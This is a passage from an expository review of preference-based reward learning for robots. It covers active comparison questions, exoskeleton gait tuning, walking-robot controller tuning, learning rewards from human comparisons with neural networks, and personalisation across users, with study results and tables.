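*Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) describes a method that draws each batch from a probability distribution favouring sets of dissimilar items. The method has a setting that needs tuning, so the researchers tuned it on 100 random rewards before testing the method on another 100. Biyik and colleagues developed the approach further in their 2024 paper, where it outperformed the simpler rules for choosing a batch. Batches also let several people answer at the same time, but this helps only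 if they want the same thing from the robot.

Bıyık and Sadigh also had ten people answer 150 questions chosen by successive elimination. About 70 questions were enough for the simulated car to drive sensibly at a fixed speed, and about 100 for the tossing robot to behave reasonably. As in the earlier study by Sadigh and colleagues, most users had very similar driving weights, because the features mostly measured ordinary good driving, such as staying in lane and not crashing. A single reward would therefore have suited most of these users. Two were exceptions, one of whom preferred a collision to leaving the road.

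The tossing task showed differences between users much more clearly. Three users wanted the object in the red basket, and most others wanted it in the green one. Some of the people who wanted green preferred that the robot throw the object far away rather than into the red basket, because a far throw at least looked like an attempt at the green one. No single reward could satisfy both groups, so this task is better evidence that comparisons can personalise a robot.

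### Rewards that are not a weighted sum

A weighted sum cannot represent every preference, even when the features are right. The middling merge in the example scores (0.6, 0.6), halfway between the brisk and gentle ones, so its reward is always the average of theirs and no weights can make it the best of the three. A passenger who finds the brisk merge frightening and the gentle one tedious may well prefer the middling one, but a robot using a weighted sum cannot learn this.

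A Gaussian process can represent such a preference. It is a probability distribution over functions, each of which here assigns a reward to every combination of features. It assumes that trajectories with similar features usually earn similar rewards, and it gives an estimate of each trajectory's reward with a margin of uncertainty. If the passenger prefers the middling merge to both the brisk and the gentle one, the estimated reward rises in the middle. The robot can still choose its questions by information gain, because this requires only the probability of each answer under each possible reward function.

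The drawback of this flexibility is that a Gaussian process learns mostly about merges similar to the ones it has shown, whereas with a weighted sum, an answer about one merge immediately affects the predicted reward of every other merge. A Gaussian process also takes a lot of computation to fit, so Biyik and colleagues suggest using it with batches, which require refitting only after every ten answers or so. Someone still has to choose the features. Neural networks can remove that requirement too, but they usually need many more comparisons.

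Some methods model what the user likes without trying to recover a reward that works in new situations. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* applies preferential Bayesian optimisation to driving, using comparisons to search for the controller settings a passenger likes best. This method suits tasks where only a few trials are practical and each answer is unreliable. Finding one good setting can take fewer questions than learning the trade-offs between features, but knowing those trade-offs would help the car decide what to do in unfamiliar traffic.

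### What the guarantees promise

Finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable in general, so these methods choose the best next question without planning further ahead. Sadigh and colleagues proved that, for any ε between 0 and 1, a robot that chooses questions this way removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Asking about three times as many is enough to remove at least 95% as much volume, since ln 20 ≈ 3.

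*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) attributes the guarantee to submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which a question removes less volume the more questions the robot has already asked. For batches of ten, Bıyık and Sadigh's proof assumes that nine questions in each batch remove no volume, so they can guarantee the same result only with ten times as many questions, though actual batches did far better.

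A robot can remove volume without learning anything. If it asks ten questions, each comparing two identical trajectories, it removes 99.9% of the volume but keeps its original belief. The guarantee still holds for this robot. Bıyık and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for information gain. Their guarantee is more useful because information gain counts only information about the weights.

Both proofs ignore sampling error and assume that the robot finds the highest-scoring question each time. They also assume that people answer according to the choice rule and that the features capture what those people want.

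Even when all of this holds, the guarantees only compare the robot with the best strategy available, which may learn very little. In the merging example, neither demonstrations nor questions about the three merges can distinguish a driver with weights (0.8, 0.6) from one with weights (0.2, 0). A robot that asked those questions forever would match the best strategy, even though they provide 0 bits of information about which weights are right.

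### Changing the scene

A robot that asks about simulated trajectories can also change the traffic in them. In the lighter traffic from the earlier example, the driver with weights (0.8, 0.6) picks the patient merge 96% of the time, while the driver with weights (0.2, 0) picks the hurried merge 60% of the time. If both drivers are equally likely, the answer gives the robot an average of 0.30 bits of information about which driver it is asking.

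*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automates this search for better scenes. In each candidate scene, the method draws possible weight vectors from the robot's belief and selects a few that differ strongly. It plans the best trajectory for each vector and finds the pair with the highest information gain. An outer search then uses the results to choose the next scene to try. Because each trajectory is the best one for some possible user, the method avoids asking the user to compare two pointless motions.

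The researchers first tested CRED with ten simulated users per task and measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards over a wide range of feature values. The correlation reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft in varying wind, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.906 for choosing a delivery route over different surfaces. A simpler method, which planned using the robot's current best guess and some random exploration, levelled off at around 0.6. Changing the scene and planning for different possible users both contributed to CRED's results.

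They then tested it with 25 people on the table and delivery tasks. Each participant answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The table gives the median results.

| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories in random scenes | Current best guess with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the assigned reward, table task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the assigned reward, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
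| Ease of choosing (maximum 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

Random trajectories in random scenes had done well in the simulated delivery task, where CRED did not beat them. These trajectories could miss the destination, which made them more varied but apparently also harder for people to judge. A simulated user that computes the reward exactly can easily compare two strange routes, so a method that produces confusing questions can look better in simulation than it would with people. CRED's accuracy advantage over the random method on the table task was not significant, but its other accuracy advantages were.

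The researchers told participants to keep the coffee away from electronics or the delivery robot off asphalt, so the study shows that people can pass on a preference they have been given rather than their own. The instructions were less precise than the reward used to check the answers. In the delivery task, that reward made asphalt two and a half times as bad as grass, while participants heard only that they should avoid asphalt and that grass might waste energy. Someone who followed the instructions but penalized grass more than the reward did would have lowered the score without making a mistake.

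A learned reward can correlate highly with the true one and still lead to a wrong decision, just as highly aligned weights can. If progress and gap varied independently over the same range, the driving and passenger weights would give rewards with a correlation of 0.96. An inaccurate reward can also lead to mostly correct decisions. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), an earlier version of CRED, reduced the error in the learned reward by 97% on a street map compared with the best alternative, but the accuracy of the resulting policy rose by only one percentage point. The policy was already about 90% accurate before the first question, because most of the reward came from reaching the destination.

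Searching over scenes also takes a lot of computation because the robot must plan several trajectories in every scene it considers. Tung and colleagues suggest evaluating scenes in parallel to reduce the wait. Their participants judged arrows drawn over a picture of the scene, which is enough to show whether a route crosses asphalt. A passenger choosing between two merges may need to feel the acceleration, and a car cannot arrange new traffic on a real motorway for each question.

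## Comparisons for exoskeletons, walking robots and assistive arms

The wearer of a lower-body exoskeleton can walk in each gait before judging it, but most wearers cannot demonstrate one. Atalante, an exoskeleton made by Wandercraft, has 12 motorised joints and walks for people who cannot move their legs. Even an able-bodied wearer could not teach it by walking normally, because it walks flat-footed and has to balance itself and the wearer without crutches.

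None of the studies in this section tested comparisons against demonstrations. Researchers can instead test what the robot learned from comparisons against an expert's settings, a measurement of the body or a gait picked at random, but some of these tests are much easier to pass than others.

### What the wearer compares

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, searched for the gait that each wearer of the Atalante exoskeleton found most comfortable. A program had computed a library of stable gaits in advance, one for each combination of settings such as step length, so the search offered only gaits that the machine could perform. Because no known formula links these settings to comfort, the researchers had to ask the wearer.

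Their first experiment tuned only the step length, with 15 values from 8 to 18 cm. Wearers tried one gait at a time and compared it only with the one before, because people had difficulty remembering more than two gaits. They could also answer "no preference" or suggest a longer or shorter step. The researchers' method, CoSpar, treats a suggestion as one more comparison, in which the wearer prefers the suggested gait to the one just tried.

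*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the search to six settings: the length, duration, width and height of a step, and how far the pelvis tilts sideways (roll) and forwards (pitch).

### How the algorithms choose the next gait

CoSpar models the wearer's reward function with a Gaussian process and chooses gaits by Thompson sampling rather than information gain. It draws one reward function at random from the model and selects the gait that would be best if that function were the true one. At first, very different functions fit the few answers available, so the gaits vary widely. Later, most of the functions peak in the same region, so the wearer mostly walks in gaits they are likely to enjoy. Information gain can favour an unpleasant gait because the wearer's answer would be informative.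 This is a bigger drawback for someone who has to walk in the gait than for someone watching a simulated car.

After each answer, CoSpar updates its estimate of how much the wearer likes every gait. Ten values for each of six settings would give a million gaits, far too many to update while the wearer waits. The 2020 method, LineCoSpar, draws a line in a random direction through the gait it currently rates highest. It then updates its estimates only for the gaits on that line and those the wearer has already judged or suggested. The next trial uses a new line, so the search can eventually move in every direction.

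Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, wanted to learn how a wearer rates the whole range of gaits, including mediocre ones. Their method does use information gain, so it needs a way to avoid gaits that feel unsafe. After each trial, the wearer labels the gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good", and can also compare it with the previous one. A label can provide up to two bits of information, twice as much as a comparison. The method tries a gait only if

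estimated reward + 0.45 × uncertainty > threshold for "very bad"

where the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the estimate. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a gait has an estimated reward of −0.2. With an uncertainty of 0.5, the sum is 0.025 and the wearer may still have to try the gait. If answers about similar gaits reduce the uncertainty to 0.3, the sum falls to −0.065 and the method avoids it. This rule is deliberately optimistic, since an occasional bad gait on Atalante is unpleasant but not catastrophic.

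### How well the predictions held up

| | CoSpar | LineCoSpar | ROIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearers, all able-bodied | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Settings tuned | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Learning trials per wearer | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Test | Blind ranking of three gaits | Four comparisons with random gaits | Labels for ten new gaits |
| Result | All three rankings correct | 20 of 24 comparisons correct | Most labels within one category |

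The chance of getting all three CoSpar rankings right by random guessing is 1 in 216. But the three gaits came from the top, middle and bottom of the method's estimates, so they were relatively easy to rank. One wearer also tuned two pairs of settings, step length with duration and step length with width, and the rankings again matched.

The LineCoSpar test compared learned gaits with random ones, which makes it fairly easy to pass. A gait that a wearer likes better than 80% of the library will win about 80% of these comparisons, even if many better gaits exist. Four wearers chose the learned gait every time, and a fifth chose it three times out of four. The sixth preferred the random gait in three of four comparisons, so the method seems to have failed for that person. Nobody compared the learned gaits with an expert's choice or with one standard gait for everyone.

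ROIAL's result is weaker still. A method that always predicted "neutral" would be within one category of the wearer's rating unless that rating was "very bad", and the researchers had left out gaits they expected to be "very bad". However, each wearer had tried fewer than 2% of the 1,750 possible gaits, and Li and colleagues expect more trials to improve the predictions.

The differences between wearers are better evidence for personalisation. In the LineCoSpar study, the learned step lengths ranged from 8.4 to 17.7 cm, almost the whole range available. The tallest wearer, at 1.85 m, had the shortest learned step, and the shortest wearer, at 1.63 m, had one of the longest, at 16.1 cm, so a rule that gave taller people longer steps would have suited neither. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, and each learned gait includes some error. However, the wearers also disagreed about balance.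 A measure that scores gaits higher when the body's weight stays close to the supporting foot predicted all of one wearer's preferences in the test, while a measure that scores more dynamic walking higher predicted only 12.5%. For another wearer, the dynamic measure predicted all the preferences and the first measure predicted half.

### Comfort and energy

Tucker and colleagues also measured how much energy the CoSpar wearers used, but learned nothing about their preferences from this because Atalante does the walking for them. Other exoskeletons add a turning force, or torque, at the hips or ankles while the wearer walks. They can save the wearer energy, and researchers often tune them to save as much as possible. But measurements of energy use are slow and noisy because they depend on the wearer's breathing, and the setting that saves the most energy may not be the most comfortable.

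In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (Ingraham, Remy and Rouse, 2022), 24 able-bodied people adjusted the strength and timing of the peak torque on ankle exoskeletons without seeing the values. They took an average of 105 seconds to settle on a setting in each trial. Preferred torque ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres across the group, while the standard deviation of one person's repeated choices averaged 1.7. Preferred timing ranged from 54.1% to 59.2% of the gait cycle, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for one person's choices. People therefore differed clearly in the torque they wanted, but less clearly in the timing.

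According to an article on the robotics site Robohub, this is faster than having an expert choose the settings, and height and weight did not affect what people preferred. People could find their own setting again in repeated trials, but that does not show they would reject an expert's. Newcomers wanted more torque as the experiment went on, so a setting learned in the first session might soon be too weak.

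According to the University of Michigan (2022), the researchers next wanted to know how these preferences affect energy use. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with a hip exoskeleton in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*. Eleven able-bodied people used a thumbstick to adjust four timings while walking on a treadmill. They took 10.9 minutes on average, and then used 16.6% less energy than when the exoskeleton applied no torque. The researchers estimate a saving of 13.1% compared with not wearing it.

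The table compares the average preferred timings with those from earlier studies that minimised energy use. Two of those studies optimised the backward push on the thigh (extension) and the forward pull (flexion) separately, and a third optimised them together. All figures are percentages of a stride, which starts when the heel strikes the ground.

| Timing | Preferred | Least energy, optimised separately | Least energy, optimised together |
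|---|---|---|---|
| Flexion changes to extension | 95.3 | 96.0 | 92.2 |
| Peak extension | 20.0 | 21.1 | 10.2 |
| Extension changes to flexion | 44.2 | 38.7 | 32.6 |
| Peak flexion | 68.1 | 75.3 | 65.9 |

Three of the four preferred timings lie between the two energy-saving ones. The fourth, the change from extension to flexion, comes later than both. The most comfortable timing for this change may really differ from the energy-saving ones, but everyone started with it at 50%, so some people may have stopped before moving it far enough. The two sets of energy-saving timings also differ by up to 11 percentage points, partly because they come from different people and machines.

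Moving any one of the timings by up to 8% of a stride from a person's preferred setting had no significant effect on energy use. If this result holds, wearers can adjust the timings for comfort within that range without using much more energy. But the measurements were noisy, and moving several timings at once might have had a larger effect.

Schäfer and colleagues told participants to find a preferred setting that reduced the effort of walking, so the study does not cleanly test whether the two goals conflict. They also did not find which setting saved each person the most energy, so we cannot tell how much of the energy savings, if any, people gave up for comfort. They cite earlier hip exoskeleton research in which the preferred assistance did not necessarily save the most energy.

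When the two conflict, the preferred setting is right for someone who wants a comfortable walk but may be wrong for therapy. *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* points out that nobody knows whether people prefer settings that are good for them in the long term. A clinician could limit the range of settings and let the patient choose within it.

### Adjusting the machine or comparing settings

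The participants in these two experiments searched for a setting themselves instead of answering questions. Schäfer and colleagues' participants needed about a quarter of the time that an earlier study had spent finding two settings from measurements of breathing. But they changed only one timing at a time in 97.5% of their adjustments, and some tried only values on one side of the starting value. The researchers recommend adding an algorithm to guide the search by choosing the settings, which could make it more systematic.

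A 2023 study by Lee and colleagues used comparisons to personalize ankle exoskeletons with four settings. An algorithm repeatedly proposed two settings, and the wearer picked one. ASME's *Personalizing Assistance for Exoskeletons Matches User Need* explains that the system uses earlier answers to choose the next comparison. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) describes a method that also learns from pairs, updating its estimate of the wearer's reward function while the person uses the exoskeleton. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) likewise searches for the hip assistance that a wearer prefers.

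An exoskeleton setting that suits someone on a treadmill may not suit them on a hill or at another speed. According to *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026), it is unclear how one wearer's preferences in different conditions are related. Reusing answers from one condition in another could save the wearer time but could also lead to settings that don't suit them.

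### Users with paralysis

Atalante is for people with paralysis, but nobody who wore it in the CoSpar, LineCoSpar or ROIAL experiments was paralyzed. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences. Someone with little feeling in their legs might have to judge a gait mainly by their balance and the movement of their upper body, and might worry more about falling than a volunteer who can walk. A method could still learn from their comparisons, but the number of trials it needs and the best starting settings may be quite different.

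An hour of walking trials may also be harder for them. LineCoSpar took about an hour to set up and another hour to test, and wearers decided when each walk started and stopped. Thirty walks take considerable effort, even if comparing gaits is easier than demonstrating one.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that medical exoskeletons for the legs need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation in the United States, which would be a heavy burden if every user had a separately learned policy. Choosing from a library of gaits might make approval easier, since a manufacturer can test the library in advance. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) on personalising assistive robots for people with motor impairments.

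### An observer tunes a walking robot

A two-legged robot has no wearer, but a person can watch it walk and say which gait is better. In *Preference-Based Learning for User-Guided HZD Gait Generation on Bipedal Walking Robots*, Tucker, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2020) adapted LineCoSpar to learn from such judgments on AMBER-3M, a robot that walks on a treadmill. An operator compared two gaits in each round, and the method tuned five settings, including speed, step length and how fast the foot hits the ground. A program computed each new gait during the search instead of taking it from a library.

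After 30 rounds, the robot walked smoothly and recovered from disturbances. The researchers then fitted springs to its legs without adding them to the model used to compute the gaits. Many of the first gaits failed, but within 50 rounds the robot walked well again. This is evidence that comparisons can compensate for an inaccurate model of the robot, because the operator judged what the real machine did.

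The operator's choices also reduced the energy the robot used per unit of weight and distance walked. With rigid legs, this measure was 0.74 for the lowest-rated gait and 0.26 for the highest-rated. With springs, it was 1.16 and 0.33. The operator was not ranking the gaits by efficiency alone, since one rated in the middle with rigid legs scored 0.95, worse than the lowest-rated gait.

In *Learning Controller Gains on Bipedal Walking Robots via User Preferences*, Csomay-Shanklin, Tucker and colleagues (2021) tuned controller gains instead of gaits. They tuned six gains on AMBER-3M and 12 on Cassie, a more complex robot that walks without support from the side. Each of Cassie's gains could take eight values, which gave about 69 billion combinations. The operator watched each tested combination for about a minute, compared it with the previous one and labelled it "very bad", "neutral" or "very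 good".

None of the first settings let AMBER-3M walk unaided. After 50 trials, which took an hour, the method had found three settings that the operator called "very good". Cassie took 100 trials and two hours. The researchers ran the Cassie experiment once with an expert and once with a newcomer, and both times the method's final choice was the gait the operator had liked most. The newcomer still relied on an expert, who had set the range for each gain the method tuned and the values of the other gains.

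Both studies present comparisons as a way to avoid tedious tuning by hand, and the 2020 paper states that they make the process much shorter. Neither study timed an expert tuning the same robot by hand or compared the expert's gaits with its own. The gaits clearly improved from the first ones, but those were often so bad that an expert would probably have improved on them too.

These experiments are also weak evidence about personalisation. The operator of AMBER-3M first considered whether the robot could walk, then whether it could withstand disturbances, and last whether the gait looked good. Almost everyone would want the first two. Comparisons were useful here mainly because a person can recognise good walking without knowing which parameter values produce it.

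### Handovers and gestures

Tastes can differ more when a robot arm hands somebody a cup. One person may want the cup quickly, while another may want the arm to stay away from a family heirloom. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) had people rank the motions of a JACO arm as it handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon. People also ranked the gestures of Blossom, a small social robot, for expressing happiness, sadness and anger.

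A ranking gives more information than a single choice. Four motions can be ranked in 24 ways, so one ranking can provide up to 4.6 bits. The method treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the user picks the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two.

The researchers compared three ways to choose the motions. The first, information gain, gives options that do not get better over time. The second, an evolutionary method called CMA-ES, samples motions from a region and moves the region towards those the user ranks highly. Its options improve but can become too similar to tell apart. The third, CMA-ES-IG, is the researchers' own method. It samples motions in the same way as CMA-ES and then shows the user the most informative ones.

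They first tested these methods on 100 simulated users, each of whom ranked four motions in each of 30 rounds. The scores below summarise all 30 rounds, and higher is better. Besides alignment, the table gives quality, which is the average reward of the motions each method showed.

| Measure | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, 8 features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
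| Alignment, 32 features | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Quality, 8 features | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Quality, 32 features | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

With eight features, all three methods learned about equally well, but information gain kept showing motions that were no better than average. The real arm had only four features and Blossom six, so CMA-ES-IG probably helped users mainly by showing them better motions rather than by learning their preferences more accurately. In the user study, people found CMA-ES-IG more intuitive and easier to use than the other methods with both robots.

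The study compared ways of asking for rankings, but did not test them against demonstrations or an expert's choice of motion. It still relied on demonstrations, because the researchers sampled from them to generate the 1,000 handovers and 1,500 gestures in their datasets. Someone unable to move the robot arm could still choose how it should hand them a cup, but only from motions based on other people's demonstrations.

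## Learning without hand-written features, and across users

In the study by Dennler and colleagues, the robot arm could learn how people like to be handed a cup only in terms of four features the researchers had chosen. A neural network can learn a reward without such a list, but it usually needs many more answers. Researchers have tried to reduce that number by learning more from each answer and by reusing answers from earlier users.

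### What a network can express and what it costs

With a weighted sum, the robot in the merging example has only two numbers to learn. The reward networks in *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) are fairly small, but each has more than 70,000 adjustable numbers.

Like a Gaussian process, a network can represent the preferences of a passenger who likes the middling merge best. But many settings of its parameters fit the passenger's answers and give different predictions for merges the passenger has not judged. If the merges a passenger picked all took place behind a white van, a network that learns from camera images might predict that the passenger likes white vans. A short list of hand-written features that leaves out colour prevents this mistake, whereas a network needs more answers to correct it.

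Tung and colleagues asked six questions per task, and Bıyık and Sadigh's simulated car drove sensibly after about 70 questions. Experiments with neural networks have often used between 500 and 10,000.

### A backflip from 900 answers

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that people could train such a network in a reasonable time. Their method runs three processes at once:

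1. The robot acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the network currently predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips from the robot's attempts, each one to two seconds long. They say which clip is better, that the two are equally good, or that they cannot compare them.
3. The network adjusts its predictions to fit all the answers so far.

The network predicts a reward for each moment and adds these up over each clip. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the two totals into the probability of each answer. The method assumes people answer at random 10% of the time, so it allows a 5% chance of a wrong answer even when the choice is obvious. To select questions, it trains several networks on different samples of the answers and asks about the clips on which their predictions differ most. This is a crude substitute for information gain, and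 on some tasks it worked worse than choosing questions at random.

The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. After 900 answers, given in less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and repeat. Answering only required recognising a good attempt. Nobody had written a reward for a backflip, and a person with two legs has no obvious way to demonstrate one for a one-legged robot.

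The researchers gave these answers themselves, and they knew how the method worked. For other tasks they hired contractors, who had only a one- or two-sentence description of each task. With 700 human answers per task, the robot did nearly as well on eight simulated tasks as when it trained on the reward the tasks' designers had written. Contractors answered for six of the eight, and each task had only one run with human answers.

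The person has to keep answering while the robot learns. When all the answers came at the start, the network learned only part of the reward, and the policy learned to score well on that part without doing what the person wanted. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. This is a serious drawback for a real robot because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the user has to stay involved during early attempts that may be unsafe.

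The backflip is good evidence that comparisons can teach a motion nobody can demonstrate. But almost everyone would agree on what a backflip looks like, so it is weak evidence that comparisons can teach what one particular person wants.

### From 500 answers to 50

Some of the later reductions in user effort come from the robot's own experience, which it gathers without the user's help. PEBBLE, a method that Lee, Smith and Abbeel published in 2021, lets the robot explore before the user answers any questions. It also rescores all the robot's past attempts whenever the learned reward changes, so the robot can keep learning from them.

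Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, go further by training part of the reward network to predict a compressed description of the next state from the current state and action. This training can use every movement the robot has ever made. By the time the person's answers arrive, the network already treats actions with similar outcomes as similar, so the answers only have to show which outcomes the person prefers.

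The researchers tested this on three simulated walking and running tasks. They scored each method by the reward the robot earned during training, as a percentage of what it earned when trained on the designed reward. With 50 answers per task, one version of their method averaged 65%, while PEBBLE averaged 31%. PEBBLE needed 500 answers to reach 72%.

The saving in answers was much smaller for robot arms. On a button-pressing task with 2,500 answers, PEBBLE scored 37% and a second version of the new method scored 49%. The version that had done well at walking failed to learn the task.

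### Learning only a correction

Often somebody already has a rough idea of the reward. Cao and colleagues keep this prior reward fixed and train a network to add a correction, or residual:

R(s, a) = R₀(s, a) + R′(s, a)

where s is the state, a is the action, R₀ is the prior reward and R′ is what the network learns from comparisons. The prior can be a formula that an engineer wrote, a reward function generated by a language model, or a reward that IRL inferred from demonstrations.

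Suppose a carmaker's standard reward gives progress and gap a weight of 0.7 each. The brisk, middling and gentle merges then all earn 0.84. For the passenger who likes the middling merge best, the network only has to learn to add a little to that merge's reward, without changing the rest of the carmaker's reward.

A simpler approach is to train one network on the prior knowledge and then continue training it on comparisons. When Cao and colleagues tried this on a button-pressing task, the robot never succeeded more than 20% of the time, because the network almost stopped changing after the switch to comparisons. When they kept the prior fixed and added a separate correction, the robot's success rate reached 100%.

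Such arm tasks usually used 5,000 answers. When the researchers cut this to 500, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while their method's stayed at 85% or more with priors from an engineer or a language model. Their method also did better when some answers were wrong. With 10% wrong, it pressed the button 98.8% of the time with an engineer's prior, compared with 16.0% for a method without one. With 15% wrong, the figures were 46.0% and 2.3%.

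The robot can learn even with a bad prior. The network receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn that lower values are better. When the researchers reversed the prior, the robot still learned to press the button. But a bad prior can waste answers. GPT-5 wrote a reward for walking that gave the robot half the maximum for standing still at the right height, and the network had to offset this before the robot could make progress.

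| Study | Simulated task | Answers | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight robot tasks | 700 per task | Mostly contractors | Close to training on the designed reward |
| Christiano and colleagues | Backflip | 900 | The researchers | Repeated backflips |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Walking and running | 50 per task | A program | 65% of the designed-reward score |
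| Metcalf and colleagues | Pressing a button | 2,500 | A program | 49% of the designed-reward score |
| Cao and colleagues | Arm tasks | 500 | A program | At least 85% success with a good prior |
| Cao and colleagues | Opening a window | 400 | Five volunteers | Faster learning and more success than PEBBLE |

The lowest numbers come from programs that always prefer the clip with the higher designed reward. These numbers measure how fast a robot can recover that reward from perfect answers, but people may want something else. In the window experiment, Cao and colleagues displayed each clip's designed score above it as a guide. They report that most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip in comparisons like the example they show, because a motion that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect.

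A program would have given the opposite answer. The researchers do not say how often this happened in the 400 questions, and "most" of the five people may mean three. They also measured only whether the window opened, not whether the volunteers liked how the arm opened it.

### Using answers from earlier users

A robot can often learn what a new user wants from fewer answers if it knows which wishes were common among earlier users. If nine in ten earlier passengers wanted the weights (0.6, 0.8) and the rest wanted (0.8, 0.6), the robot can start with a 90% belief in the first. One gentle answer then raises that belief to 98%, compared with 83% from an even start. The robot learns more slowly for a passenger who wants brisk merges, because it needs two brisk answers instead of one before it favours the right weights.

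Meta-learning trains a reward network on answers to comparison questions about many earlier tasks, so that a few answers are enough to adapt it to a new task. Cao and colleagues cite Hejna and Sadigh (2023) as an example, and note that such methods often assume the old answers are still useful for the new task. For personalisation, each earlier user could count as a task.

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses each user's answers to infer a hidden type, represented as a short list of numbers. One network, shared by all users, predicts the reward from the motion and the type. The method therefore needs a new user's answers only to estimate their type, not to train a whole network.

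Kim and colleagues instead sort users into a few groups and learn one representative reward for each. Their method, PREC, first trains a shared network to predict how the robot's state will change, using everyone's trajectories but none of their answers. It then repeats two steps:

1. For each user, it calculates how probable their answers are under each group's reward, and assigns them to the group that explains them best.
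2. It retrains each group's reward on the answers of its members, giving everyone else's answers a small weight so that a group with few members does not fit their mistakes.

At the end, PREC trains one policy per group, so a manufacturer has only a few to test.

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking robots with 30 simulated users, who differed in how much they cared about qualities such as posture, energy use and speed. Each user gave 50 or 100 labels of "good" or "bad" to short clips, a simpler kind of answer than a comparison. With three or five groups, PREC gave users a higher average score than one shared policy, a separate reward for each user, or hidden types. It also gave the worst-off 30% of users a higher score. Most of the advantage remained when the researchers altered 28% of the labels.

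The poor result for hidden types is weak evidence against them. Kim and colleagues had to adapt the method to robot control themselves, and they acknowledge that methods that model each user in more detail can do better when users give more answers. Fifty labels per user were too few to identify the types.

All 30 users took part in the training, so the experiment does not show how many answers a new user would need. Choosing among five policies takes at most 2.3 bits of information, so in principle three perfectly informative yes-or-no answers would be enough. If each answer provided 0.35 bits, as in the first comparison of brisk and gentle merges, it would take about seven.

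### A user unlike all the earlier ones

Suppose every earlier passenger wanted either brisk or gentle merges, and PREC has formed those two groups. A new passenger who wants a moderate merge has to join one of them. More answers will not help, because the robot uses them only to choose a group, and neither group's reward ranks a moderate merge highest. A method that infers hidden types has a similar problem, since its network has learned to interpret only the types of earlier users. A correction learned from the new passenger's own answers could still lead the robot to the moderate merge, but it might take about as many answers as starting from scratch.

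The robot could at least detect that a passenger fits neither group. At β = 10, someone in the brisk group would choose the middling merge over the brisk one 31% of the time, and someone in the gentle group would choose it over the gentle one just as often. A passenger who chose the middling merge five times in a row against each of the others would therefore be very unlikely to belong to either group. The robot could then ask more questions instead of assigning the passenger to the nearest group.

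The PREC results suggest that some users fare badly. On a four-legged robot called Ant, users scored 0.47 out of 1 on average, but the worst-off 30% scored 0.17. The gap was much smaller on a two-legged robot, where the average was 0.58 and the worst-off 30% scored 0.48. Grouping may not be the only cause, because a low score can also mean the robot never learned to move the way those users wanted.

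Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, tested a personalised driving system on new users, though the system learns from driving and questionnaires instead of comparisons. It learns how people's questionnaire answers relate to the way they drive, so a new driver only has to fill in the questionnaire. The researchers trained it on 25 drivers and report detailed results for two of them and two new ones. The car's driving fell into the right cluster of styles on 11 of 12 simulated routes for each of the familiar drivers and on 10 of 12 for each of the new ones.

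A difference of one route is encouraging, but neither new driver was unusual. One drove assertively, like the first of the familiar drivers, and the other drove cautiously, like the second. The test also measured only whether the car drove like the driver, not whether the driver liked how it drove.

### Adjusting large robot policies

Developers now train large policies on demonstrations of many tasks. A vision-language-action model, for example, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. These models can often do the task, but they mostly don't adapt to how the user wants it done.

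In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave six such models simulated household tasks along with a stated preference, such as working faster or picking up a mug by its handle. When the preference was about how to move, the best model completed 97.5% of the tasks but scored only 24% for satisfying the preference. Further training on demonstrations of the preferred behaviour raised the score across all kinds of preference to 82%. The score fell to 28% in rooms with a new layout, partly because the robot failed more of the tasks. The benchmark covers only preferences users can put into words.

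Comparisons can also help adjust a policy that already works. *FDPP* (2025) learns a reward from comparisons and then trains the policy to earn more of it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy so that the robot can still do its task. People compare single states in this method. Christiano and colleagues found that they needed many more comparisons to get the same results with single frames than with clips.

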